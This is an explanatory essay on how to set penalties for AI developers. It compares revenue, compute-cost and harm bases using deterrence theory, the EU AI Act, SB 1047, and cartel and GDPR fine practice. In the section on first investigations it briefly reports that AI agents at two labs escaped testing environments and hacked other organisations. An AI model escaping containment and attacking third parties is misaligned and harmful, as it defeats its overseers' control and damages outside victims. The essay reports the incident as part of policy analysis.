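# Choosing the base for AI penalties: revenue, compute cost or harm caused

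## What a penalty base is and how a penalty deters

A penalty base is the quantity from which a court or regulator calculates a penalty. For a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), lawmakers have three obvious choices: the company's revenue, the cost of the computing power used to train its model, and the harm the model caused. Some laws outside AI use the money the offender gained or saved by breaking the rule.

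A law might require developers to test, before releasing a large model, whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. Suppose a developer skips the test to save money and avoid delaying the launch, and a regulator later finds out. The regulator might charge 3% of the developer's yearly revenue, 10% of what it spent on training the model, or, if somebody used the model to black out a city, the cost of the blackout. These penalties can differ greatly even though the violation is the same. A start-up that has spent heavily on training but sold very little would owe almost nothing if the penalty were based on revenue, a good deal if it were based on training cost, and nothing if it were based on harm, unless harm had occurred.

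Each of these bases has already appeared in an AI statute or bill. The European Union's AI Act uses revenue. Its penalty clause for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission's *Article 101*, lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (revenue from sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has held this power only since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, used both compute cost and harm. Its text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have let the state's attorney general seek up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive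 damages, which go beyond the victims' loss.

### Trigger, base, rate and cap

A penalty rule has four parts. The trigger is the event that makes the penalty payable, such as a breached duty or an injury. The base is the quantity the regulator starts from, and the rate is the share of it the offender pays. The cap is the highest penalty the law allows.

People often confuse the base with the cap, and the AI Act invites the mistake. Its 3% is a cap. Below that ceiling the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and no formula in Article 101 ties the sum to turnover. A provider with €20 billion in turnover can owe at most €600 million and might owe a small fraction of that. (The €15 million alternative matters only to providers with turnover under €500 million, since above that level 3% is the larger figure.)

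In competition law, the base and the cap of a fine can come from different quantities. *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) describes how the European Commission starts from a cartel member's sales in the affected market but cannot fine it more than 10% of its worldwide turnover. American courts also start from affected sales, but their cap is the greatest of $100 million, twice the cartel's gain and twice the victims' loss. When a fine reaches its cap, the quantity used to set the cap in effect becomes the base.

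The trigger for a penalty is a separate choice from its base. Under SB 1047, the compute penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A developer that skipped a test without causing such harm or risk might have owed nothing under that clause. Article 101 requires only that the provider infringed the rules intentionally or negligently. A legislature could swap the two triggers, charging a share of compute cost for a missed test alone or a share of revenue only after an injury.

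The trigger does change how large the penalty has to be. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics, gives the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. If the state penalises the firm only after a spill, it must charge $10 million, but a $1 million penalty for using the tank deters equally well because the firm pays it every time instead of one time in ten. The firm is also more likely to have the smaller sum. However, the state can measure the loss after an accident, whereas to penalise the act it must estimate the expected harm in advance. That is difficult for a skipped test on a new AI model, because there is no long record of accidents to base the estimate on.

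A penalty that applies only when a company breaches a duty has a further weakness, which Polinsky and Shavell regard as fundamental. A company that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it does too much of the risky activity. The penalty would give an AI developer that ran every required test no reason to release fewer or less dangerous models.

### The deterrence condition

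The modern theory of penalties starts with Becker's assumption, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Offenders need not have an unusual character, but their costs and benefits differ from other people's. Polinsky and Shavell make explicit that the gain can be a saving, such as the price of pollution equipment a factory didn't buy.

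A skipped safety test is that kind of gain. Write *c* for what the developer saves by skipping it, *p* for the probability that the developer has to pay a penalty, and *F* for the size of the penalty. The developer complies only if

*c* < *p* × *F*.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Since *F* is the rate *r* times the base *B*, the condition becomes *c* < *p* × *r* × *B*, or

*B* > *c* / (*p* × *r*).

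A statute sets one rate for all developers, but the cost of a precaution (*c*) and the chance of detection vary by developer and violation. Any variation in the fine therefore has to come from the base. If the base is large where *c* is small, or small where detection is unlikely, the fine will be wrong however carefully legislators chose the rate.

Suppose skipping the test saves $10 million, the regulator catches and fines one offender in five, and the fine is 3% of annual revenue. To deter the developer, the fine must exceed $50 million, which requires revenue above about $1.67 billion. A developer with $1 billion in revenue faces a fine of $30 million and an expected penalty of $6 million, so it skips the test. A developer with $10 billion in revenue faces a fine of $300 million and an expected penalty of $60 million, so it runs the test, though the two developers' models may be equally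 dangerous. To deter the smaller developer without changing the rate, the regulator would have to catch more than one offender in three.

The condition assumes that a firm treats a one-in-five chance of losing $50 million the same as a certain loss of $10 million. Bageri and colleagues call this risk neutrality a natural assumption for firms and their managers, but a start-up that a single fine could ruin may well fear the one-in-five chance more than the certain loss.

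Wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions also weaken deterrence in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model. Wrongful convictions do so because a company that may be fined anyway gains less by obeying. If the authority lets off 20% of the guilty developers it investigates and fines 10% of the innocent ones, the difference between the expected penalties for breaking and obeying the rule shrinks by 30%, and the fine in the example has to rise from $50 million to about $71 million to deter as well as before. Whether a developer tested a model adequately is a matter of judgment, so error rates like these seem plausible.

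Because *p* and *F* are multiplied, a state can also spend less on inspectors and charge higher fines. In the simplest version of the theory, the best fine is everything the offender owns, paired with a low chance of detection. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that many scholars have found this result unrealistic, but they still think actual fines are usually too low. They cite a 1989 estimate by Cohen that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33% of the harm, excluding restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. The estimate is old and incomplete, but it suggests that corporate penalties are more often too small than too large.

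### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

The standard argument for penalties is that developers may not choose the right amount of safety on their own, because they pay for precautions while other people bear much of the harm. Polinsky and Shavell define the social objective as minimizing the sum of precaution costs and the expected harm that remains. A company considering only its own finances counts its precaution costs but only the part of the harm that it bears itself.

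Suppose the $10 million test would prevent $40 million of expected harm, making it worth running for society. If only a twentieth of that harm, $2 million, would reach the developer through lost customers and lawsuits, the developer is better off skipping the test. Adding the smaller company's $6 million expected penalty raises the total to only $8 million, still less than the test costs. A penalty is meant to make the developer account for the rest of the harm, so Polinsky and Shavell's formula sets the right fine at the harm divided by the probability of having to pay. In this example, the fine is $40 million divided by one fifth, or $200 million.

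Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tried to price the missing part for the most capable models in the extreme case, where AI kills everyone. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. Jones then ran a model over a wide range of assumptions, with the extinction risk ranging from zero to 2% and the spending from useless to highly effective. Optimal spending averaged more than 8% of GDP a year when the model gave no weight to future generations. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that optimal spending was zero in about a third of the scenarios, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have worked.

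The inputs are guesses, so the 8% figure deserves little trust, but current spending would be too low even if the right figure were much smaller. One per cent of US GDP is over $310 billion a year, and Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The calculation includes the lives of the whole population, whereas a developer's shareholders can lose only their own lives and their investment. Jones describes the race between laboratories as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory reasons that slowing down alone would not remove the danger.

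Companies can under-invest in safety even when catastrophe isn't a risk. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, and deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk. When the supplier makes its model safer, all of its customers have fewer accidents, but the supplier recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. It may therefore spend less on safety than would be best even for the industry's own profits. The customers, competing with one another, generally spend more than would be best for those profits. A company's safety research can also benefit its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likens this research to basic science, which has high initial costs and results that spill over to others. A fine for skipping a known test does little to encourage such research,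 since no regulator can penalise a company for failing to invent a test.

### When a penalty deters too much

Becker observed that if deterrence were the only aim, the state could push the chance of conviction close to certainty and set every punishment above the offender's gain. But he measures the damage from an offence as the harm minus the offender's gain, and for some forbidden acts the gain exceeds the harm. A penalty over-deters when it stops such acts.

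Suppose the law requires a second test, which costs $50 million and would also prevent $40 million of expected harm. Running it wastes $10 million that might have paid for better safety work. With a $200 million fine, the expected penalty is $40 million, and a developer would rightly skip the test. But the developer with $10 billion in revenue faces an expected penalty of $60 million, so it runs the test. The 3% rate therefore deters the small company too little on the first test and the large company too much on the second. It produces the right fine only for a company with revenue of about $6.7 billion.

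Vague rules make over-deterrence worse. Polinsky and Shavell note that when the regulator measures care imperfectly, a developer will often take more care than the standard requires, in case the regulator makes a mistake. Bageri and colleagues mention a result by Katsoulacos and Ulph that the best fine is in certain cases zero when firms cannot tell whether the authority will judge their conduct harmful, but doubt that it applies to cartels, which only do harm. Releasing an AI model is different, since most releases do a good deal of good. In Tsoy's model, higher fines for accidents raise spending on safety and cut profits, which may slow the adoption of AI, and overly strict safety requirements can drive the supplier out of the market.

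How much this worry matters depends on the harm at stake. Even a small reduction in the chance of a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars justifies a very large fine for skipping a precaution that costs a few million. The worry is stronger for paperwork duties and tests of doubtful value, where a percentage of a giant company's revenue can far exceed any harm the violation could have caused.

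### Four tests for a base

The deterrence condition, together with the two ways in which a penalty can miss, gives four questions to put to any base.

1. Does it move with the harm, or with the temptation to violate? A base that follows the harm makes developers weigh the damage they might do. One that follows the savings from a violation removes the reason to commit it. When courts make errors, harm is the safer guide, as Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, argue. A base that follows neither will be right only by luck.

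2. Can a regulator measure it? Bageri and colleagues grant that sales figures may be easy to apply, while finding them very hard to justify in economic terms. Harm has the better justification and is often the harder thing to count. SB 1047 tried to make compute cost measurable by valuing it at average cloud market prices, whatever the developer had really paid.

3. Can the state collect the resulting penalty? A company cannot pay more than it has. Where its assets fall short of the harm divided by the probability of paying, Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts too little deterrence, and a higher rate does not help.

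4. Can the developer shrink the base cheaply? If it can, it will change its accounts and leave its conduct alone. In the example above, the developer with $10 billion in revenue might book $8.5 billion of it through a sister company that the fine does not reach. Its expected penalty drops from $60 million to $9 million, and skipping the $10 million test pays again. The drafters of SB 1047 expected something of the sort: the bill told courts to look past a corporate structure if the companies had built it to limit their liability unreasonably and it would frustrate recovery of the penalty.

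## How fines based on revenue are calculated, and whether they deter

The European Commission has long based fines on revenue, especially for cartels, in which rival companies secretly fix prices or divide up customers. Cartel law therefore has a published formula, a long record of decisions applying it, and economists' attempts to work out whether the fines were large enough, all of which AI law still lacks. Data protection law has its own, newer method, which the AI Act's fines closely resemble.

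### A European cartel fine, step by step

The European Commission has no legal duty to publish a formula for its fines. It issued one in 1998 and replaced it in 2006. Its *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021) says it did so because the first formula set fines too low for large companies, repeat offenders and members of long-running cartels.

The European Commission starts with the company's yearly sales of the cartel's product in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), normally in the last full business year of the cartel. It takes a share of those sales, up to 30%, depending on how serious the infringement was. Gentile, Reims and Petrov (2021), in *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases*, reviewed decisions up to mid-2020 and found that this share was 15 to 17% in most cartel cases. The highest was 25%, for makers of marine hoses who together held 90%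 of the market and had both fixed prices and rigged tenders. For other breaches of competition law, the Commission used 2 to 11%.

The European Commission then multiplies the result by the length of the infringement. Under the 2006 guidelines, a few extra months could count as half a year, but the Commission now counts days. It also adds an "entry fee" of 15 to 25% of one year's sales, however briefly a company took part in the cartel, because members of short cartels would otherwise pay little.

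The next step adjusts the sum to the individual company. A repeat offender can pay up to 100% more for each earlier infringement, though Gentile and colleagues found that increases of 50 or 60% were usual. Sony paid 30% more in a case about professional videotape because it refused to answer oral questions during an inspection and an employee shredded documents. A company with a limited role in the infringement pays less.

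The fine is then capped at 10% of worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. Companies that confess get their discount after the cap. The first to bring sufficient evidence can avoid the entire fine, the next can save up to half, and a company that settles saves 10%.

Suppose a manufacturer sold €200 million a year of the cartel's product for four and a half years. It has one earlier infringement and a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, and it was the third company to confess.

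| Step | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity and duration | €200m × 17% × 4.5 | €153m |
| Entry fee | plus €200m × 17% | €187m |
| Repeat offence | plus 50% | €280.5m |
| Cap | 10% of €2bn | €200m |
| Leniency | minus 25% | €150m |

The cap reduces this manufacturer's fine by €80.5 million before leniency. A rival with the same record and a turnover of €10 billion would pay about €210 million, with no reduction from the cap.

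The calculation uses two revenue figures. The first is affected sales, which the Commission considers a good indicator of harm, since a cartel that lasts twice as long or covers twice the sales probably does about twice the harm. The second is worldwide turnover, which only limits what the company has to pay. Europe's competition authorities gave a reason for keeping the two figures separate in joint principles published by France's Autorité de la concurrence (2020). They wrote that the gain an offender expects from an infringement may have no direct relation to its overall turnover.

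The EU courts have largely upheld the formula. Gentile and colleagues found no company that had persuaded them to lower its gravity percentage, though several won reductions because the Commission had miscounted how long they took part in the cartel. The Commission reported in 2011 that more than 90% of the value of its fines survived appeal. Lawyers can therefore estimate a cartel fine fairly well in advance, but not yet a fine for breaching the AI Act.

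### The American method

American judges consult the US Sentencing Guidelines, which have been advisory since 2005. For price-fixing, the calculation starts from 20% of the company's affected sales over the whole life of the cartel. The United States Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, chose 20% as a stand-in for customers' losses so that courts wouldn't have to measure them in every case. It estimated that price-fixers gain on average 10% of the selling price, and doubled the figure because customers lose more than the cartel gains. For instance, some customers stop buying the product at the higher price.

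The judge then multiplies this base fine by a factor that depends on the company's culpability score. Every company starts with five points. It gains points if it is large and senior managers took part, if it has offended before, or if it obstructed the investigation, and it loses points for cooperating. Five points give a multiplier between 1 and 2, and ten or more give one between 2 and 4. In price-fixing cases the multiplier cannot fall below 0.75, so the fine is between 15% and 80% of affected sales.

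With the same sales in dollars, the manufacturer in the example would have $900 million of affected commerce and a base fine of $180 million. With five points, the range would be $180 million to $360 million. But the statutory maximum is $100 million unless twice the gain or twice the loss is larger. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2012, prosecutors who rely on the larger figure in a contested case have had to prove the gain or loss to a jury. American law therefore accepts sales as a proxy for harm up to $100 million, and requires evidence of the gain or loss for higher fines in contested cases. The European cap depends only on the size of the company.

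### From a cap to a fine in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, sets two caps on fines. The maximum is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for lesser breaches, and €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher, for serious ones, such as ignoring an order from the regulator. The regulation lists factors for setting fines below these caps, such as the number of people affected, the harm they suffered, whether the company acted deliberately and what it gained or saved, but it gives no formula for turning them into an amount.

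The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out a five-step method in its *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023). The regulator first decides which conduct it is punishing and whether it amounts to one infringement or several. It then picks a starting amount, adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, makes sure the fine does not exceed the legal maximum, and finally checks whether it is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

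Most of the calculation goes into setting the starting amount, which is a share of the legal maximum: up to 10% for an infringement of low seriousness, 10 to 20% for a medium one and 20 to 100% for a serious one. A company with a turnover of €10 billion that commits a medium infringement under the 4% cap faces a maximum of €400 million and a starting amount of €40 million to €80 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, where the fixed €20 million sets the cap, the regulator may reduce the starting amount, to as little as 0.2% of it for the smallest companies.

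The Board's method uses worldwide turnover from the start of the calculation, whereas competition law applies total turnover at the end, where it often doesn't affect the fine. For a large company, doubling worldwide turnover doubles the starting amount for the same infringement, even if the extra revenue comes from a business with no connection to the data. The Board has therefore made worldwide turnover the base for the fine, even though the 4% is nominally a cap.

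### Whose turnover counts

A subsidiary may earn very little while its parent earns billions. EU competition law addresses this by treating them as parts of an "undertaking", which means any entity engaged in economic activity, regardless of its legal form or financing. An undertaking can consist of several companies, so the Commission can calculate the 10% cap from the whole group's turnover if the parent exercised decisive influence over the subsidiary during the infringement.

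Gentile and colleagues describe several cases in which the EU courts enforced limits on the doctrine. Parker Hannifin, an American engineering group, was not liable for what a business it acquired had done independently before the purchase. Eni, the Italian energy company, avoided a 60% increase in its fine for repeat offending. The Commission had not addressed its earlier decisions to Eni, so Eni had never had a chance to show that it did not control the subsidiaries involved.

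The Court of Justice extended the concept to privacy fines in February 2025. ILVA, a Danish chain of furniture shops, was accused of mishandling the data of at least 350,000 former customers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (cinquième chambre)* (2025), the prosecutor asked for a fine of about €201,000, based partly on the turnover of ILVA's parent, the Lars Larsen Group. The city court in Aarhus considered ILVA alone and imposed about €13,400. On appeal, a higher Danish court asked the Court of Justice whose turnover should count.

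The Court held that "undertaking" means the same in the GDPR as in competition law, so the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole group. The regulator must still set the actual fine by the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and the other factors the GDPR lists. The group matters there too, because the fine has to suit the payer's real economic capacity. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide, had proposed a narrower role for group turnover. Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups* reports that she would have counted it only as an adjustment, where the parent was involved and the infringement concerned the group as a whole.

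The ruling raised the maximum fine for ILVA more than it raised the likely fine. ILVA's own turnover was about €241 million, and 4% of that is less than €10 million, so the maximum would have been the fixed €20 million. Using the group's turnover of about €881 million raises the maximum to roughly €35 million. Even the prosecutor was asking for less than 1% of that. The ruling matters more when a small subsidiary of a very rich group does something dangerous, and some AI laboratories are subsidiaries of this kind.

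Pingen (2025), in *ECJ*, suggests that the judgment could set a precedent for the AI Act, but the Act's wording leaves room for argument. The Court relied on a GDPR recital that expressly points to the competition-law meaning of "undertaking", whereas Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers developers of general-purpose models, refers only to the provider and its turnover. The 2026 amendments mention providers "forming part of the same undertaking", which a developer could cite as a sign that lawmakers distinguish the provider from the undertaking. But Article 101 also requires fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, the same words from which the Court derived the need to consider economic capacity. So even if a court limited the 3% cap to a subsidiary's own sales, the parent's wealth could still raise the fine towards that cap.

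Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. That figure assumes that revenue from Google's search advertising counts when the infringement concerns an AI model. If it doesn't count, the fine would be much smaller.

### The AI Act's caps and procedure

The AI Act has two main penalty clauses. Article 99 covers AI systems and leaves most fines to national authorities. A company that uses a prohibited practice, such as social scoring, can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The limit is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. Article 101 covers providers of general-purpose models, whom the Commission fines directly, with a single cap of €15 million or 3%. Even if the developers of the most capable models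 fail to assess a risk of mass casualties, their maximum fine is less than half the maximum for a prohibited practice.

Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for model providers that withhold information or refuse access to a model. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 101 has no such tier. It sets the same 3% cap for breaking the substantive rules, misleading the Commission, ignoring the measures it requests and denying it access. A single cap seems the better design, because with a lower cap for concealment, a developer that had skipped a risk assessment might be better off hiding the fact than admitting it.

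The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated 20 July, sets out the procedure for these fines. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages. It must impose any fine within five years of the conduct or, if the conduct continued, within five years of the day it stopped. Requests for information and similar steps restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

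Neither Article 101 nor the procedural regulation gives a formula for calculating fines. A developer can work out the maximum fine but has little basis for estimating how much it would actually owe.

That gap affects deterrence. In the earlier example, the developer with $10 billion in revenue ran the $10 million test because skipping it carried a one-in-five chance of the full 3% fine, an expected penalty of $60 million. If the Commission instead followed the Data Protection Board and set the starting fine for a medium infringement at 10 to 20% of the maximum, the fine would be $30 million to $60 million and the expected penalty only $6 million to $12 million. That is close to the cost of the test, so the developer would have little or no financial reason to run it.

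The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it has opened proceedings. It can do this if it finds an infringement at first sight and sees an urgent risk of serious damage. This power may worry developers more than the fine, because a blocked launch costs them money immediately, and the amount does not depend on last year's turnover.

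Similar rules are planned for AI systems. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those inside very large online platforms and search engines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft regulation of 12 October on how the Commission would run cases about these systems. The draft has the same five-year period and ten-year limit, and the Commission planned to adopt it before the end of the year.

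### The first investigations

The Commission had imposed no fine under Article 101 by early December 2026, but it had begun requesting information from model providers. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the Act, sent the first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers whose models count as posing systemic risk got additional questions.

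OpenAI and Anthropic received further requests in October, after AI agents at both companies escaped from testing environments during the summer and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

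Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiry and noted that it is uncertain whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research, and both escapes happened during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but lawyers quoted in October doubted that reading. If the lawyers are right, a fine of any size would fail to deter some of the most dangerous things a developer does, because *p* in the deterrence condition is zero.

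Other factors also keep *p* low for now. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, and the AI Office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of turnover. Christoph recalls that it opened several cases within months of starting enforcement, but none led to a fine in the first year. He thinks the platforms still took compliance more seriously once the Commission began asking questions.

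### Whether cartel fines deter

Cartels provide the best evidence because their gains are easier to estimate than those of most offences. The Commission cites an OECD review that found a median price increase of 15 to 20% in a selection of cartels. At that level, the overcharge makes up 13 to 17% of a cartel member's sales revenue. A fine set at the usual gravity percentage of 15 to 17% therefore takes back roughly what the company gained, and the entry fee adds about one more year's gain. Fines of this size would be enough to deter cartels if every cartel were certain to be caught.

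In *Fines Against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, Combe and Monnier (2011) examined the fines that the European Commission imposed on 64 cartels between 1975 and 2009. They estimated each cartel's illegal gain from the affected sales, the likely overcharge, the profit margin under competition and how much less customers would have bought at the higher price. They then calculated a "restitutive" fine, which takes back the gain, and a larger "dissuasive" fine, which allows for the chance of never being caught. They concluded that the actual fines were mostly too low to deter, even though the 2006 guidelines had raised them substantially.

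Allain, Boyer, Kotchoni and Ponssard replied the same year in *The Determination of Optimal Fines in Cartel Cases*, whose subtitle calls underdeterrence a myth. Their main objection is that a cartel member decides each year whether to keep breaking the law, rather than deciding once and for all. Each time, it weighs another year's profit against the risk of being caught that year.

These approaches give very different estimates of the fine needed to deter a cartel. A company that sells €100 million a year of the cartel's product and gains €15 million a year from the overcharge would gain €75 million over five years. At a rate of 17%, its fine would be €102 million. If the chance of detection is 15% a year, dividing the whole gain by 15% gives a deterrent fine of €500 million, about five times the actual fine. Dividing a single year's gain by 15% gives €100 million, so the actual fine would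 be just enough to deter.

Allain and colleagues are right that a yearly probability of detection should be paired with a yearly gain. But their reasoning works best for a fine that stays the same whenever the cartel is detected, and the Commission's fine starts small and grows. In the example, a member caught after one year would pay €34 million. A company that stays in until the Commission catches it gains €100 million on average and pays about €130 million, so it would be better off obeying the law. A company that plans to quit after five years can expect to gain about €56 million and pay about €35 million, ignoring the chance of later detection. On these figures, the formula deters long cartels but not short ones, and a larger entry fee would help more than a higher gravity percentage.

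The chance of detection and the size of the overcharge are also uncertain. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that American authorities caught 13 to 17% of cartels each year, and Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, estimated about 13% for the EU. Both studies covered only cartels that the authorities eventually caught, so the true chance may well be lower. Connor and Lande had found average overcharges of 31 to 49% in a survey of past estimates, but Boyer and Kotchoni (2015), in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?*, corrected the available estimates for bias and arrived at about 15 to 16%. If the cartel in the example raised prices by 30%, its gain would rise from €15 million to about €23 million a year, and it would profit even if it ran until it was caught.

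These studies compare fines with what theory requires and do not examine what companies did. The direct evidence is less encouraging. In the decisions Gentile and colleagues reviewed, the Commission applied repeat offending more often than any other aggravating circumstance. It imposed its largest increase, 100%, on the chemicals company Akzo Nobel because a series of earlier cartel penalties had not led the company to change its conduct. However, this evidence covers only companies that fines failed to deter, since nobody can count the cartels that fines prevented.

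In *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement*, Block, Nold and Sidak (1981) tracked the price of white bread in American cities and found that bakers' mark-ups fell when the Justice Department stepped up its enforcement against price-fixing. They attributed the fall mainly to the damages that customers could claim afterwards in private lawsuits, since the criminal penalties of the time were slight. A fine alone might therefore not have lowered prices.

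### What companies did under the GDPR

Researchers can study behaviour more closely under privacy law, because part of what a website does with its visitors' data is visible from outside. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used before and after the GDPR became enforceable in May 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of these vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. No regulator had yet fined anybody under the new caps, so the websites were reacting to the law and the threat of fines.

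By the end of 2018 the reduction had disappeared except among advertising vendors, the category that regulators were watching most closely. The caps of 2% and 4% did not change during those months. The study cannot separate the threat of a fine from the rest of the law, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies had first overestimated *p* and then corrected themselves.

Evidence on the fines themselves comes mostly from share prices. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford, Al-Nemrat, Ghorashi and Davidson, 2023) found that companies lost an average of about 1% of their market value in the days after a fine was announced. In nearly all cases the loss was far greater than the fine. Investors may have expected lost customers, lawsuits or further investigations, and the study does not show that any company handled data more carefully afterwards.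 It does suggest that the fine can be a small part of what a listed company loses when it is caught. A privately held AI developer has no share price, so deterring it depends more on the fine itself.

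## Where revenue misleads, and how it can be shrunk

Revenue is easy to look up, but it may have little to do with what a company gains by breaking a rule or with the harm it does. Bageri and colleagues identified three problems this causes with cartel fines. Some of these problems also apply to AI developers, whose fast growth, unsold models and rich parent companies create others. A company can also reduce the revenue that a regulator counts, or dissolve the subsidiary that owes the fine.

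### Three distortions in cartel fines

A cap based on total turnover allows larger fines for diversified companies. In the earlier example, it lowered the manufacturer's fine but not that of its larger rival, which had done no more harm but also sold other things. Bageri and colleagues point out that a company at risk of prosecution might therefore stay out of other markets, though they doubt that this is common.

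The usual defence of these caps is that bankrupting an offender removes a competitor from its market. Bageri and colleagues answer that the firm can often resume business under new owners, who may have fewer ties to the old cartel, and that high fines protect competition in other industries by deterring cartels there. If politicians insist on a cap, Bageri and colleagues would tie it to the cartel's profit or its customers' loss.

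A fine on affected sales can also push a cartel to raise its prices further. Suppose the cartel sells a quantity *Q* for total revenue *R*, and each unit costs *m* to make. With probability *p* it will pay a fine of *r* times its revenue. Its expected profit is

(1 − *pr*) × *R* − *m* × *Q*.

Profit is highest when one more unit would add exactly as much to the first term as to the second. If *MR* is the revenue from one more unit, this first-order condition is

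(1 − *pr*) × *MR* = *m*, or *MR* = *m* / (1 − *pr*).

Without a fine, the cartel would expand its sales until *MR* = *m*. A fine on revenue raises the right-hand side of this equation. Each further unit brings in less than the one before, so the cartel meets the new condition by selling less, at a higher price. A fine on profit changes neither output nor price, because it scales down revenue and cost by the same factor, which cancels out.

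Bageri and colleagues simulated a market in which the number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price, and each unit costs 30 to make. A cartel that ignored fines would charge 65. In the benchmark case, the authority has a 40% chance of catching the cartel, does so 70% of the way through the cartel's natural life, and takes 30% of its revenue up to that point. The fine raises the cartel's best price to about 66.6. Customers then lose 7.78% of their surplus, on top of the harm the cartel was already causing them. Surplus is the difference between what customers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. If the authority catches the cartel only at the end of its life, the loss is 11.35%.

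The benchmark rate is high. The European Commission's usual percentage plus the entry fee comes to about 20% of sales for a cartel lasting four or five years, and at that rate the simulated loss is 5.05%. Bageri and colleagues also concede that managers would have to be well informed and forward-looking to set prices this way. A fine large enough to deter the cartel removes the overcharge, so the damage is greatest when fines are substantial but too low to deter the cartel.

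The remaining distortion comes from differences in profit margins. If two companies each make €10 million from a cartel, one on sales of €50 million and the other on sales of €500 million, a fine of 20% of sales costs the first €10 million and the second €100 million. Companies at the end of a long supply chain tend to pay more, because their prices include the cost of everything they bought. To see how large the differences could be, Bageri and colleagues collected the revenue and profit of companies that the European Commission had fined. The last column below shows what a fine of 10% of revenue would take from each.

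| Company | Cartel product | Revenue divided by profit | 10% of revenue as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nippon Electric Glass | Glass for television tubes | 5.8 | 58% |
| ExxonMobil | Paraffin wax | 12 | 120% |
| Unipetrol | Synthetic rubber | 91.7 | 917% |
| Panasonic | Refrigeration compressors | 117.4 | 1,174% |

The twentyfold gap shows how widely margins vary, but it probably exaggerates the error in cartel fines. The ratios appear to use companies' ordinary profits, whereas companies join cartels for the extra profit. A cartel that raises prices by 15% gives each member extra profit of about 13% of its sales, whatever its margin was before. Affected sales are therefore a better measure of the illegal gain than the table suggests.

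### Which distortions reach AI developers

The price effect barely matters for AI fines. Any company with some power over its prices has the same incentive to raise them when it expects to lose a share of its revenue. But a one-in-five chance of a 3% fine is an expected loss of only 0.6% of revenue, which in the simulated market would reduce customers' surplus by about 0.5%. Higher prices are also a more serious problem in cartel cases, because a cartel's overcharge is the harm that competition law is meant to prevent, and a fine that increases the overcharge adds to that harm. When an AI developer skips a safety test, charging slightly more for its model does not make the model more dangerous.

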